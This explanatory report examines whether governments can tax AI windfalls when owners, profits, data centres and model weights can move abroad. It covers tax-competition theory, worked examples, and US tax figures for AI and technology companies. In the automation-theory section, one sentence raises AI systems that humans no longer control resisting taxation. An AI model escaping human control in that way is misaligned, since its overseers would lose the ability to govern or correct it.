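# Can states tax or retain AI-generated wealth when capital and compute move freely?

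## What exactly would be taxed, and which parts of it can move?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has made a small number of companies and their owners very rich within a few years, and governments want a share of that wealth to pay for public services and redistribution. An AI windfall is income or wealth from AI far above what was needed to attract the investment. Much of this wealth can move abroad. An owner can emigrate, a company can book its profits in another country, a developer can build its next data centre elsewhere, and anyone who holds a trained model can copy it in minutes. How much of a windfall a state can keep depends on which of these moves are feasible.

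Proposals for taxing AI differ mainly in what they would tax. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) traces the debate to older ideas for a robot tax and lists several proposals from 2026. The investor Mark Cuban suggested a tax on every token, the unit of text or other data by which AI use is usually measured and priced. Senator Elizabeth Warren argued for an excise on the energy that data centres use. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, suggested a 3 percent levy on revenue from model use. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, described in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), would instead tax ownership. Large AI companies would pay a one-time tax in shares, which would be used to start a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund owned by the state.

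### Where a customer's dollar goes

Anthropic is a good example because it had to disclose its finances before selling shares to the public in the autumn of 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). Of each dollar of revenue, 58 cents went on compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Another 10 cents went to staff, including more than 6 cents in shares. That left about 32 cents for all other costs and profit.

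The 58 cents pay for electricity, buildings and technicians, and provide the profits of data centre owners and chip makers. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts the 2024 gross margin of the dominant vendor of graphics processors, the chips on which much of AI runs, near 75 percent, meaning that about three quarters of what buyers paid was left after the direct cost of making its products. This suggests that the chip maker earns a good part of the profit in the chain, although the figure is two years old and the vendor still had to pay for research and overheads out of that margin. Financiers also take a share. Anthropic will lease some of its Broadcom chips from a new company funded by three banks and the investment firm Blackstone, as Dina reports. Once deliveries start in 2027, part of the customer's dollar will go to lenders and investors as a return on that capital.

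The developer's profit is thin or absent, depending on the source. Sacra, a private-company research firm, gives an operating loss of $1.26 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, cites an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent for the third quarter, which leaves out some costs. He also notes that shareholders should expect no dividends. They gain when the share price rises, and that gain may become taxable if they sell (Fortune, 2026).

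Most of the new wealth has appeared in share prices, which run far ahead of profits. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, when its sales ran at a little over $47 billion a year. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson 2026) calculates the revenue that would justify that price. If investors want a 15 percent annual return and the company eventually keeps 25 cents of each dollar of revenue as free cash, Anthropic needs yearly revenue of about $1.47 trillion in ten years. With a 10 percent return and a 40-cent margin, it needs $386 billion. In the more demanding case, roughly three quarters of the company's value comes from cash it would earn after year ten. A state that taxes only profits could therefore wait a decade or longer for most of its money, while a state that taxes wealth could collect now, but on value that may never turn into profit.

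Some of the gain never reaches an AI company. According to Sacra, Anthropic gets 74 percent of its revenue from its largest customers, about 11,900 of them, each spending at least $100,000 a year. Suppose a law firm pays one dollar for AI and saves five dollars of staff time. The remaining four dollars may become profit for the partners, higher pay for the remaining staff or lower fees for clients. Peterson adds that firms with factories or distribution networks may capture profits that the model developer does not.

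How much AI-generated wealth a state can tax depends a lot on how AI is priced. Price and Suresh (2026), in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a study for the research organisation RAND, compare two cases. If a few monopolists own the AI, most of the wages it replaces become company profit, which a state can at least try to tax. If AI sells at close to the cost of inference (running a trained model to answer requests), competition leaves little profit anywhere, and the gain goes to consumers as cheaper goods. Income and profit taxes don't capture that gain, and a sales tax applies only to the lower price.

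### Normal returns and rents

How heavily a state can tax a return depends on whether the investor would have invested without it. Suppose a data centre costs $1 billion and its owners could earn 8 percent a year elsewhere at the same risk. The first $80 million of yearly income is the normal return, and they would not have invested for less. If the data centre earns $200 million a year, the other $120 million is economic rent, the part of a return above the minimum needed to keep an asset or activity in its present use.

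Suppose $50 million of the $120 million comes from a cheap grid connection that no other site can offer, and the other $70 million comes from running a model that rivals cannot match. Both sums are rent, and taxing either does less harm than taxing the normal return. The $50 million is location-specific rent, which the owners would lose if they left, but they could earn the $70 million from a data centre in another country.

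Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, use much the same definitions and give unimproved land, radio spectrum and unique datasets as sources of rent. They also point out that a high return on a risky investment may only be compensation for the risk. An investor who puts the same amount into ten start-ups and loses everything on nine needs a tenfold return on the tenth just to break even. A tax office that looks only at the tenth could mistake the gain for an enormous rent. For the same reason, nobody can tell from a share price how much of today's AI fortunes is rent in the strict sense.

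### Four grounds for a claim

If a design firm in Germany uses an American company's model on servers in Norway, and one of the company's shareholders lives in France, four states have some basis for taxing the proceeds. The United States can claim tax based on residence because the company is legally based there, and France can do the same because the shareholder lives there. Norway can claim tax based on source because the servers located there generate income. Germany can claim a destination-based tax because the customer is there.

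A state that owns shares, by contrast, collects its part of the gain as an investor, wherever the company or its customers are. The shares need not give it any say in how the company is run. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes one class of shares that has the same economic rights as ordinary shares but no vote. It also describes a single share, controlled by the founders, that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters but no economic rights.

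These grounds are worth very different amounts to different states. The United States is home to OpenAI and Anthropic, and Wossnig argues that its problem is how to share a rent that stays in the country. A country that buys its AI from abroad, such as the United Kingdom, can tax the workers, robots and servers on its territory, but the rent on the model leaves as a licence fee. In his simulation, taxes on corporate profit, robots and compute largely miss that fee. A tax on AI revenue earned in the country does reach it, as does a withholding tax, which the state takes from the payment as it crosses the border. This result follows fairly directly from the simulation's assumptions that the rent goes abroad and equals about an eighth of national output, so the simulation illustrates the importer's problem clearly but does not estimate its size.

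### Four kinds of movement

"Capital will leave" can mean at least four things, and evidence about one of them says little about the others.

Owners can emigrate, which takes them out of reach of a residence-based tax but leaves the company, its staff and its servers where they were. Wossnig models emigration separately from hiding wealth, because a resident who under-declares a fortune reduces the tax base without moving. A drop in declared wealth after a tax rise therefore does not prove that people have left.

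A company can move profits to another country without moving staff or machines. One part of the company charges another a transfer price for the use of a patent or a model, and that price determines which country the profit appears in. Price and Suresh single out the transfer of intellectual property to foreign subsidiaries as a scheme that the United States should close off.

Companies can build their next data centre somewhere else. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from a US technology-policy think tank that opposes such taxes, cites Brazil and Mexico as newly popular locations for data centres, along with the ambitions of the United Arab Emirates. Faivre and Cen, who are open to taxing AI, also expect that a tax on electricity or water could lead companies to look for the cheapest jurisdiction. Existing data centres stay where they are, and they can bring in substantial tax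 revenue. Loudoun County in Virginia lowered the tax burden on its residents in 2025, partly thanks to property tax from data centres, as Fortune reports. The chips inside are less tied to one place, since owners replace them every few years and can install the next set elsewhere.

Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, can be copied across a border as easily as any other file, but the copy is worth little without chips to run it and a legal right to charge for it. A developer can put the weights on servers in ten countries while one company in one country keeps the right to the income, or it can sell that right to a subsidiary abroad and leave the file where it is.

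The ratings below are what one would expect from the mechanics alone, before any evidence on how owners and companies behave.

| Tax base | How it escapes | Expected mobility | Evidence that tests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners' wealth and capital gains | The owner emigrates or under-declares | Medium | Moves by rich people after wealth-tax changes; results of exit taxes, which charge unrealised gains on departure |
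| Company profits and rights to models | Transfer prices, sale of rights to a subsidiary | High | Where multinationals book profit; results of the global minimum tax |
| Existing data centres | Owners install the next chips elsewhere | Low | Property and electricity taxes on data centres |
| Planned data centres | The developer builds in another country | High, unless power is scarce | Siting decisions and tax breaks |
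| Sales to local customers | Sellers withdraw or disguise the sale | Low | Digital services taxes, which charge large companies' revenue from local users |
| Shares that the state owns | The company shifts value to another entity | Low | Record of sovereign wealth funds |

### Why governments worry, and whether they should

Wages are missing from the table because workers seldom move to avoid tax, which is one reason governments rely so heavily on taxing wages. About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026). Payroll taxes bring in 36 percent of revenue and individual income taxes bring in 49 percent, about four fifths of which falls on wages and retirement income. Price and Suresh give a higher figure, 84 percent for 2024, but they count all individual income tax as a tax on labour. Wossnig reports that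 taxes make up about a third of the cost of employing a worker across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

If AI turns wages into profits, that income is taxed at lower rates. Price and Suresh calculate that US corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match those on labour. Projections by John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab, reported in TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026), show a milder effect. With rapid AI growth, federal revenue in 2030 could be up to $216 billion (3.3 percent) higher. In that scenario revenue still rises despite the shift towards capital, but by about half as much as it would if labour and capital kept their 2026 shares of income.

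It is unclear whether the shift has begun. Labour's share of US income looks low, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, but automation is a doubtful explanation. ITIF argues that the income labour lost went to housing and to the self-employed, and that the share going to machinery, robotics and AI has not risen. Part of the fall is pay relabelled as profit. Jared Bernstein's *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* cites work by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick that attributes about a third of the decline to business owners who take their pay this way to save tax.

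The timing does not fit AI well either. *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (Joel Prakken, Haver Analytics, 2026) removes tariffs and other indirect taxes from the calculation and finds no decline in labor's share since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), by four New York Fed economists, finds that the fall since the pandemic resembles those in earlier business cycles. Gregory Daco of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, cited in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), thinks recent productivity gains also predate AI.

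Long (2026), in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, another ITIF piece, takes the objection further. In her model, labour's share would have to drop from 57 to about 52 percent in a single year before tax revenue fell. Over the past 73 years it has declined by an average of 0.1 percentage points a year. For revenue to stay below its starting level for ten years, the share would have to fall to about 21 percent. The arithmetic is fine, but staying above the starting level is a weak test. A government whose revenue stood still for ten years, while the economy and the demands on it grew, would be in serious trouble long before her model showed a loss.

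The objection holds up better for the past than for the future. Prakken himself thinks early software agents may explain why labour's share fell from 69 to 61 percent between 2000 and 2022, and he expects a fall in that share to be the surest sign that AI agents are spreading. In the abstract reproduced in TaxProf Blog's *Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner on AI and Fiscal Policy* (2026), Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner call the nature, timing and size of AI's effects highly uncertain and look for policies that would work in several scenarios. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) also raises the possibility that Congress will shift more of the tax burden to capital if jobs disappear. Even if wages do not fall, a government can want a share of the fortunes made from AI.

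## What does economic theory predict when capital can leave?

Economists first worked on this problem by studying local government. A town that taxes factories to pay for its schools risks losing the next factory to a neighbouring town, and a country that taxes data centres runs the same risk. Zodrow and Mieszkowski (1986), in *Pigou, Tiebout, Property Taxation, and the Underprovision of Local Public Goods*, and Wilson (1986), in *A theory of interregional tax competition*, modelled this risk formally. Wilson found that governments need not compete on taxes in theory, but argued that under realistic conditions they must.

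In the simplest model, a country is too small to affect the return that investors can earn elsewhere, and investors accept nothing less after tax. When the country taxes capital, they withdraw some of it until the rest is scarce enough to earn the usual return plus the tax. Workers stay but have less equipment, so they produce and earn less. The tax therefore falls on whatever cannot leave. In Zodrow and Mieszkowski's paper that is land, so landowners bear the loss.

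### A worked example

Suppose output per worker is the square root of capital per worker, k. One more unit of capital then adds 1/(2√k) to output, an amount that shrinks as k grows. If the world return is 5 percent, investors keep adding capital until 1/(2√k) = 0.05, so k is 100 and output per worker is 10. Capital owners receive 5 percent of 100, which is 5, and the worker receives the other 5 as a wage.

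Now the country taxes capital at 1.25 percent of its value. Capital must earn 6.25 percent before tax to stay, so k falls to 64. Output drops to 8, of which the owners get 3.2, the state 0.8 and the worker 4. The owners lose nothing, because the 36 units that left earn 5 percent abroad. The worker loses 1.0, while the state collects only 0.8. Even if the state gives the worker all the revenue, the worker is worse off than before the tax. A tax of 0.8 on wages would have been better for the worker, as long as hours worked stayed the same.

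The damage grows with the tax rate. Wilson's *Theories of Tax Competition*, a later survey, puts the cost to residents of the last dollar of revenue at 1/(1 − τε) dollars, where τ is the tax as a share of the pre-tax return and ε measures how strongly investment reacts to its cost. In the example, τ is 0.2 and ε is 2, so the last dollar costs workers about $1.67. A government that notices this will spend less on public services than it otherwise would. It will usually ignore the tax revenue that other countries gain from the capital it drives out. When every government reasons this way, all of them set taxes too low.

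The result depends on taxing capital where it is used. If the state taxed its residents on their capital income wherever they invested, moving a server abroad would save them nothing, and they would have to emigrate to avoid the tax. Foreign investors, who would not owe the tax, would keep capital at 100 and the wage at 5. Owners also have no reason to move capital to avoid a charge that pays for something it uses, such as the roads and public services a data centre needs. Wilson points out that a region loses nothing when capital leaves if the tax only covered the cost of serving it.

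### Large countries

A country large enough to affect the world return on capital can shift part of the tax onto investors. The table extends the example to a country that starts with half the world's workers and capital, and to a tax that every country adopts. Both cases assume that the world's total capital is fixed.

| | No tax | Small country taxes alone | Half the world taxes alone | Every country taxes |
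|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital per worker | 100 | 64 | 76 | 100 |
| Output per worker | 10 | 8 | 8.7 | 10 |
| Wage | 5 | 4 | 4.36 | 5 |
| Tax revenue per worker | 0 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 1.25 |
| Owners' return after tax | 5% | 5% | 4.5% | 3.75% |

When the large country taxes capital, enough of it moves abroad to lower returns there too, which makes leaving less attractive. Its workers lose 0.64 while the state collects 0.95. If every country charges the same tax, owners can't avoid it by moving their capital, so they pay all of it, as Zodrow and Mieszkowski show. This is the basic argument for international tax agreements.

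Most theorists expect small jurisdictions to tax mobile capital less than large ones do. *Tax and the City* reports this as the common view, but in its own model of local governments, competition pushes taxes down more in large jurisdictions, which may end up with lower taxes than small ones. Size probably helps the United States tax mobile capital more than it helps Ireland, but it doesn't guarantee that the United States can keep its taxes higher.

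### Rents that stay and rents that travel

So far the tax has fallen on the normal return. Suppose the state instead taxes only the data centre's rents of $120 million a year, of which $50 million comes from its grid connection and $70 million from its model. The state can take nearly all of the $50 million, because that rent is tied to the site.

The owners can take the $70 million with them, and it pays to do so when

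(home rate − foreign rate) × rent > cost of moving.

On a rent of $70 million a year, moving from a home tax rate of 25 percent to a foreign rate of 10 percent saves $10.5 million a year. The owners will move if the annual cost of moving is less than that, with any one-off expense spread over the years in which they expect to save tax. Very large rents are hard to keep at home when the cost of moving does not grow with them. If lawyers and restructuring cost $7 million a year, a rent of $70 million stays at home as long as the gap between the two rates is no more than ten percentage points. For a rent of $7 billion, the gap can be no more than a tenth of a point.

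How much the home country can tax also depends on whether the owners can move the rent abroad without moving the building. If they had to abandon the site, they would lose the $50 million that comes from its grid connection. They would keep $63 million of the other $70 million abroad, so the home country could tax the whole $120 million at up to 47.5 percent before moving became profitable, even if the move itself cost nothing. If they can sell the rights to the model to a foreign subsidiary and leave the servers running, only the $50 million from the grid connection is tied to the home country.

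Clusters of talent and suppliers hold companies in place in much the same way. Suppose an AI developer earns a rent of $1 billion in San Francisco, where engineers and investors are close by, but would earn $900 million in a country with a 10 percent tax. It would keep $810 million there, so it would stay in San Francisco at a tax rate of up to 19 percent. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel 2025), an essay on inequality after full automation, makes a similar point about urban land, which is valuable because other people are nearby. Governments can tax that value because moving a large group of people at once is expensive and hard to coordinate. But each company that leaves makes the cluster a little less useful to the others, and a company can keep its engineers there while booking its profits elsewhere.

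A state can also raise only a limited amount by taxing things that cannot move. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources receive around 5 percent of world income. Urban land adds to the tax base, but if a tax exceeded the whole return on land, nobody would want to own it.

### The rate that raises the most money

A tax office rarely knows what it would cost each taxpayer to move. Economists therefore summarise the response of a whole tax base in one number, the elasticity e, which is the percentage by which the base changes when the share that taxpayers keep changes by one percent. If the base would be B without a tax, then at rate t it shrinks to B(1 − t)^e, and revenue is

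R = t × B(1 − t)^e.

A slightly higher rate brings in more from the base that remains but loses revenue on the part that disappears. The gain and the loss cancel when 1 − t = e × t, which gives

t = 1/(1 + e).

Revenue peaks at a tax rate of 80 percent when the elasticity of the tax base is 0.25, 50 percent when it is 1, and 20 percent when it is 4. If the base is perfectly mobile, the revenue-maximizing rate is zero.

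A government should not want the rate that raises the most money, because the formula for it leaves out the fall in wages. In the worked example, a 20 percent tax on the return cut capital income before tax by 20 percent, from 5 to 4, so capital income has an elasticity of exactly 1. Revenue is therefore highest at a rate of 50 percent, where the state collects 1.25 and the wage drops from 5 to 2.5.

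It also leaves out other taxes. A billionaire who emigrates because of a wealth tax stops paying income tax too, so the rate that maximizes wealth tax revenue is higher than the rate that maximizes total revenue. The value of e is not fixed either. It changes with foreign tax rates and with how long people have had to react, and a government can lower it by closing loopholes or charging people who leave. A few companies and founders hold much of the AI tax base, and each of them either stays or leaves, so an average taken from thousands of past taxpayers may be a poor guide to what they will do.

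### What to tax as machines replace labour

Korinek and Lockwood apply the same reasoning to wages. They account for wages rising when people work less, which changes the formula for the revenue-maximising tax rate to 1/(1 + ε(1 − α)), where α is capital's share of income and ε now measures how strongly work responds to pay. As capital's share grows, this rate rises, but labour's share of income shrinks, leaving less to tax. If ε is 0.5 and labour receives 60 percent of income, a labour tax can raise at most 46 percent of output. If labour's share falls to 20 percent, the maximum is 18 percent.

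Korinek and Lockwood describe two stages of automation. In the first, machines do most of the work but people still consume most of what the economy produces, and they would rely mainly on consumption taxes such as value-added tax (VAT). A steady consumption tax of 25 percent is equivalent to a 20 percent tax on wages and existing wealth, since either way people's money buys a fifth less. It does not discourage saving, because people face the same rate whether they spend now or later. A tax on the normal return to capital does discourage saving, so they would keep it in reserve in case evasion limits what consumption taxes can raise. Under this approach, a state should tax the tokens that households buy but exempt those that businesses use in production. They estimate that replacing all US taxes would require a consumption tax of about 37.5 percent.

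In the second stage, AI systems own most of the capital and use much of the output for their own purposes, which a tax on human consumption cannot reach. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing these systems to harvesting a growing tree, where taking more now leaves less to take later. In their simplest model, the best tax is about 4 percent of the systems' capital each year, equal to the rate at which people discount the future. That figure is sensitive to the assumptions, and rises to about 11 percent if people are less willing to shift consumption between years and capital yields 20 percent.

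In both stages they would heavily tax any rents a government can identify. A cash-flow tax could do this in principle. It lets a company deduct the whole cost of an investment at once, so the state in effect pays part of the cost and receives the same share of the proceeds. The state therefore gains nothing overall from an investment that earns only the normal return. But it also has to refund losses on the same terms, which is difficult in practice.

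Their model has only one economy, so capital cannot leave. Their argument that a state can tax rents at close to 100 percent without harm holds for rents from the grid connection, but not for rents from an AI model that its owner can take abroad. Consumption taxes work better when capital is mobile, because moving the servers does not change what their owners spend at home. But the owners can still emigrate, and someone who spends only a small fraction of a fortune each year will pay little tax for decades.

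Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, finds these taxes less radical than Korinek and Lockwood do. Most rich countries already have a VAT, and most also tax dividends, capital gains and company profits, whatever the theory recommends. He suggests that taxing owners helps people accept the economic system as legitimate, which may be worth far more than the lost investment. He worries more about people who lose their jobs, and would rather subsidise various kinds of work than rely on a universal basic income. He also asks why AI systems that humans no longer control would let anyone tax them. The harvesting model doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that a government can still collect taxes.

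Trammell and Patel argue that once machines can do all the work, a global and steeply progressive tax on capital will be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. They concede that a flat consumption tax would distort the economy less, but argue that ownership would still become ever more concentrated. A capital tax would need international coordination, and they think full automation will make capital even more mobile than it is now.

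Faster growth would let investors shift their capital sooner. Suppose two countries start with equal amounts of capital and investors send all new investment to the one with lower taxes. If capital earns 5 percent a year, the lower-tax country will have twice as much capital as the other in around a decade. If capital earns 100 percent, this will happen within a year. Fast obsolescence also speeds up the shift, and Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that graphics processors lose 30 percent of their value a year. Automated factories would also no longer need skilled workers nearby, and some might operate at sea or in space, outside any country's jurisdiction.

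Their most worrying argument is that the agreement itself could become hard to enforce. Tax havens today have small economies, so larger countries can sanction them without much harm to themselves. If growth came from capital alone, a haven that attracted enough of it could outgrow the countries trying to discipline it. All this assumes full automation, and much of it would not apply while companies still depend on scarce engineers.

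Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, also say that capital taxes would often need cooperation, but they cite Trammell and Patel for this, so it is not independent support. Their own prediction is that AI software will become so plentiful that its share of income falls towards zero, while chips and robots become the bottleneck and account for almost all income. A token tax would then slowly lose its base, and states would have to tax hardware. They also mention a proposal to base companies' payments into a public fund on domestic sales, which a company could not reduce by moving its machines.

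*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht 2026), a reply to Trammell and Patel, argues that coordination would not solve everything, because people could avoid even a uniform worldwide tax by saving less. In the worked example, if savers everywhere insist on 5 percent after tax, a worldwide tax has the same result as the small country's tax, with capital at 64 and the wage at 4, because less capital gets built. Albrecht admits that savers may not be this inflexible, and his argument is about the long run. It is a good objection to taxing the normal return while workers still depend on capital for their wages. It does not apply to rents, which by definition are returns investors did not need in order to invest.

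### Is the prediction right?

In August 2026 Richard McKenzie of the University of California, Irvine, made the popular version of the mobility argument in the Wall Street Journal ("It's Hard to Tax Things That Move"). He wrote that higher taxes on wealth easily lead to lower revenue and economic decline, because capital can move and governments cannot. A reply on TaxProf Blog said that whether people behave this way is an empirical question.

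That seems right. Raising a tax lowers its own revenue only if the rate is already above the revenue-maximising rate, 1/(1 + e), where e is the elasticity of the tax base with respect to the share of the return left after tax. For a tax that takes 20 percent of the return, this requires an elasticity above 4. The required elasticity is lower if emigrants take their other tax payments with them, but McKenzie still needs an estimate of the actual elasticity, and the fact that capital can move does not provide one.

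According to TaxProf Blog, California billionaires have responded to Proposition 40, a one-time tax on their wealth, more by fighting it politically than by leaving, and have put nearly $40 million of new money into the campaign against it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the tax depended on where people lived on January 1, 2026, and moving after that date would not have helped them. Google co-founder Sergey Brin moved to Nevada shortly before the deadline and has also given more than $100 million to a group that opposes the tax.

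The blog's other case is China, which introduced a 20 percent income tax on offshore trusts and an exit charge in July 2026. Offshore vehicles may hold as much as $1.2 trillion for the country's richest people. A Singapore lawyer who advises wealthy clients saw no way to restructure around the tax. Moving assets abroad therefore does not always prevent a government from taxing them, but China also has capital controls, and a state without them might collect much less.

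## How much have governments collected from the AI boom so far?

Most of what governments have collected from AI comes from ordinary taxes that predate the boom, and revenue trends differ widely between countries. US corporate tax receipts have fallen while profits have risen. South Korea, which makes memory chips for AI, expects its corporate tax receipts to grow by 61 percent in 2026. California collects billions from employees who are paid partly in shares, but founders owe no income tax on the rising value of their shares until they sell.

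A low tax bill can mean that the government will collect the money later or never. A company that deducts the cost of its chips early pays less tax now and more in later years, while a research tax credit permanently reduces the tax it pays.

### US corporate tax

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable (Ramzanali, 2026, *34 Ways to Tax AI*). Their losses will also reduce their tax later, because US companies can carry losses forward indefinitely and use them to offset up to 80 percent of each later year's taxable income. A developer with $10 billion of past losses that then earned $5 billion a year would pay tax on $1 billion in each of the first two years and $3 billion in the third.

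The large technology companies that sell computing power and chips do make profits. The table shows the federal tax they owed for 2025, when the rate was 21 percent. The figures for the first four companies come from *Corporate Tax Avoidance*, a database run by the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a liberal think tank. Nvidia's figures come from another ITEP publication, *Nvidia's Tax Bill Shows It's Not Just Zero-Tax Corporations* (Gardner 2026). The effective rate is current federal tax as a share of pre-tax US profit.

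| Company | US profit | Federal tax | Effective rate | Shortfall from 21 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $144.4bn | $11.4bn | 7.9% | $19.0bn |
| Microsoft | $100.9bn | $2.4bn | 2.4% | $18.7bn |
| Amazon | $89.0bn | $1.2bn | 1.4% | $17.5bn |
| Meta | $79.4bn | $2.9bn | 3.6% | $13.9bn |
| Nvidia | $123bn | $19bn | 15.5% | $6.8bn |

Together they owed about $37 billion on $537 billion of profit, or 7 percent, and Nvidia alone owed half of that tax. These figures cover more than AI, since Alphabet and Meta still earn most of their money from advertising. Rates were also low outside technology. ITEP found that 706 profitable US corporations paid an average of 10.4 percent in 2025, the lowest in more than forty years of its studies. ITEP calls the whole shortfall from the statutory rate "tax avoided", but that includes tax the companies will pay later and tax breaks that Congress deliberately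 gave them.

### How write-offs lower the bill

The 2025 tax law permanently lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it. Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year before the cost of its chips, and spends $5 billion on chips that last five years. In its accounts, it spreads that cost over the five years and reports a profit of $9 billion in each. A 21 percent tax on that profit would be $1.89 billion a year.

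If the company instead deducts all $5 billion at once, it owes tax on only $5 billion in the first year. Its bill is $1.05 billion, or 11.7 percent of the profit it reports. In each of the next four years it has nothing left to deduct and owes $2.1 billion, or 23.3 percent. Over the five years it pays $9.45 billion either way, but deducting everything at once lets it delay $840 million of first-year tax and pay it over the next four years. At 5 percent interest, that delay is worth about $95 million.

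The company can postpone tax for much longer if it keeps buying chips. If it buys $5 billion of new chips every year, its effective rate returns to 21 percent by the fifth year, but by then it has postponed $2.1 billion of tax, which it need not pay until it cuts its spending. If its spending grows every year, the new deductions continue to exceed the old ones and the rate stays low. Wamhoff and Gardner (2026), in *How Four Big Pro-Trump Tech Companies Avoided Taxes*, compare this to an interest-free loan that a company can keep renewing. Quartz reports that Amazon's federal tax fell from $9 billion in 2024 to $1.2 billion in 2025 while its profit rose 45 percent.

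Research deductions work in a similar way. A 2017 law made companies spread the cost of research over five years. The 2025 law restored the immediate deduction and in effect let large companies deduct what they had not yet written off from earlier years. Wamhoff and Gardner object that a tax break cannot encourage research that is already done. But the companies would have received most of those deductions over the next few years anyway, and they can use them only once, so their tax rates for 2025 are probably a little lower than they will be in later years.

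Wamhoff and Gardner also add up the tax breaks that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla reported for 2025. The last column of the table classifies each break by how it works.

| Tax break | Tax saved in 2025 | What happens to the money |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate deduction of equipment | $15.3bn | Mostly postponed |
| Immediate deduction of research, including past years | $13.8bn | Mostly postponed |
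| Extra deduction for employee shares | $9.7bn | Forgone by the corporate tax, but employees pay income tax on their shares |
| Research credit | $8.8bn | Forgone |
| Lower rate on foreign sales based on patents and similar assets | $4.5bn | Forgone |
| Losses from earlier years | $0.2bn | Relief for past losses |

By this count, $29 billion of the $52 billion in savings, a little over half, is postponed tax. The share varies by company. At Microsoft, write-offs for equipment and research come to $13.6 billion, nearly three quarters of its shortfall. At Alphabet, ITEP lists only $3.3 billion for equipment, compared with $8.6 billion for research credits, employee shares and the lower rate on foreign sales.

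The deduction for employee shares reduces government revenue less than it appears to, and the Treasury may well collect more in income tax on the shares than it loses through the deduction. When the share price rises, a company can deduct more for the shares it gives its staff than the cost it reported to investors. But the deduction saves the company only 21 percent of the amount deducted, while employees owe federal income tax on what they receive at rates of up to 37 percent.

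A 15 percent minimum tax on the profit that companies report to shareholders should have limited these savings. It applies to companies whose profit averages more than $1 billion a year. But Congress exempted fast write-offs for equipment, and the Treasury has since proposed exempting the catch-up deductions for research too. Meta had said the minimum tax would cost it about $16 billion of its savings from the 2025 law. In April it told investors that looser rules had saved it billions, according to *Corporate Tax Payments Plunge As AI Feasts on New Incentives* (Faler, 2026).

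Faler reports that US corporate tax payments were down 25 percent, or $96 billion, by September 2026, after a 15 percent fall the year before. The Congressional Budget Office's (CBO) *Monthly Budget Review for January 2026* linked an earlier drop to larger deductions for investment. AI probably explains much of the decline, since Goldman Sachs expects US AI spending to approach $600 billion this year. But nobody can yet say how much, because companies give little explanation with their quarterly payments. Many companies also finished paying a one-off charge on foreign profits in 2025, and tariff payments and refunds have made the figures harder to interpret.

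Matthew Gardner of ITEP thinks this is a bad deal for the public because companies would have built the data centres anyway. If he is right, the government is lending them money without getting any extra investment. Michel (2026), in *Not All Data Center Tax Breaks Are Subsidies*, argues that generally available reliefs, such as sales tax exemptions for business inputs, make the tax system more neutral.

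The immediate write-off is also part of the cash-flow tax that Korinek and Lockwood favour for taxing rents, and such a tax would likely raise very little during a building boom. That is a decent defence of the write-off, but the US system departs from the theory by also letting companies deduct interest, even though the write-off already compensates them for the cost of finance. Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy* points out that this can subsidise data centres built with borrowed money. The government also has to be able to tax the proceeds when they arrive, and by then the company may book them abroad.

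### Employees pay, founders wait

Many AI companies pay their staff partly in restricted stock units, which are promises of future shares. At most start-ups, The Next Web explains, the shares vest, or become the employee's property, only once the employee has stayed for a certain period and the company has gone public or been sold. A public offering can therefore make years of accumulated pay taxable on a single day. Many employees of SpaceX, which owns xAI, have units that require only the period of service, and they have been paying tax on them for years.

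If 1,000 shares vest at $100 each, the $100,000 counts as wages, and the employer withholds income tax as it does from a salary. If the employee later sells at $150, the $50,000 increase is a capital gain. If the employee sells at $60 instead, the $40,000 loss can offset other gains, but the employee still owes tax on the original $100,000. Governments therefore tax shares that vest during a boom at boom prices, even if prices fall soon afterward.

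California benefits more from this than any other US state. According to the California Legislative Analyst's Office's *California Economy and Taxes* (2026), stock pay at ten large technology companies now brings in about $14 billion a year, or 13 percent of the income tax that employers withhold. The office had earlier estimated roughly $10 billion, or 10 percent. Stock pay accounts for nearly 40 percent of the growth in withholding so far in 2026.

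Anthropic is not among those ten companies. Its share offering added about $1 billion in one-time withholding to California's receipts in November 2026. The state usually withholds 10.23 percent of stock pay, which suggests that employees received around $10 billion in shares. Federal withholding on that amount, at 22 to 37 percent, would be $2 billion to $4 billion. Anthropic itself pays no federal corporate income tax. Ramzanali's claim that AI contributes little to the tax base is therefore fair for developers' profits, but it leaves out the tax their employees pay.

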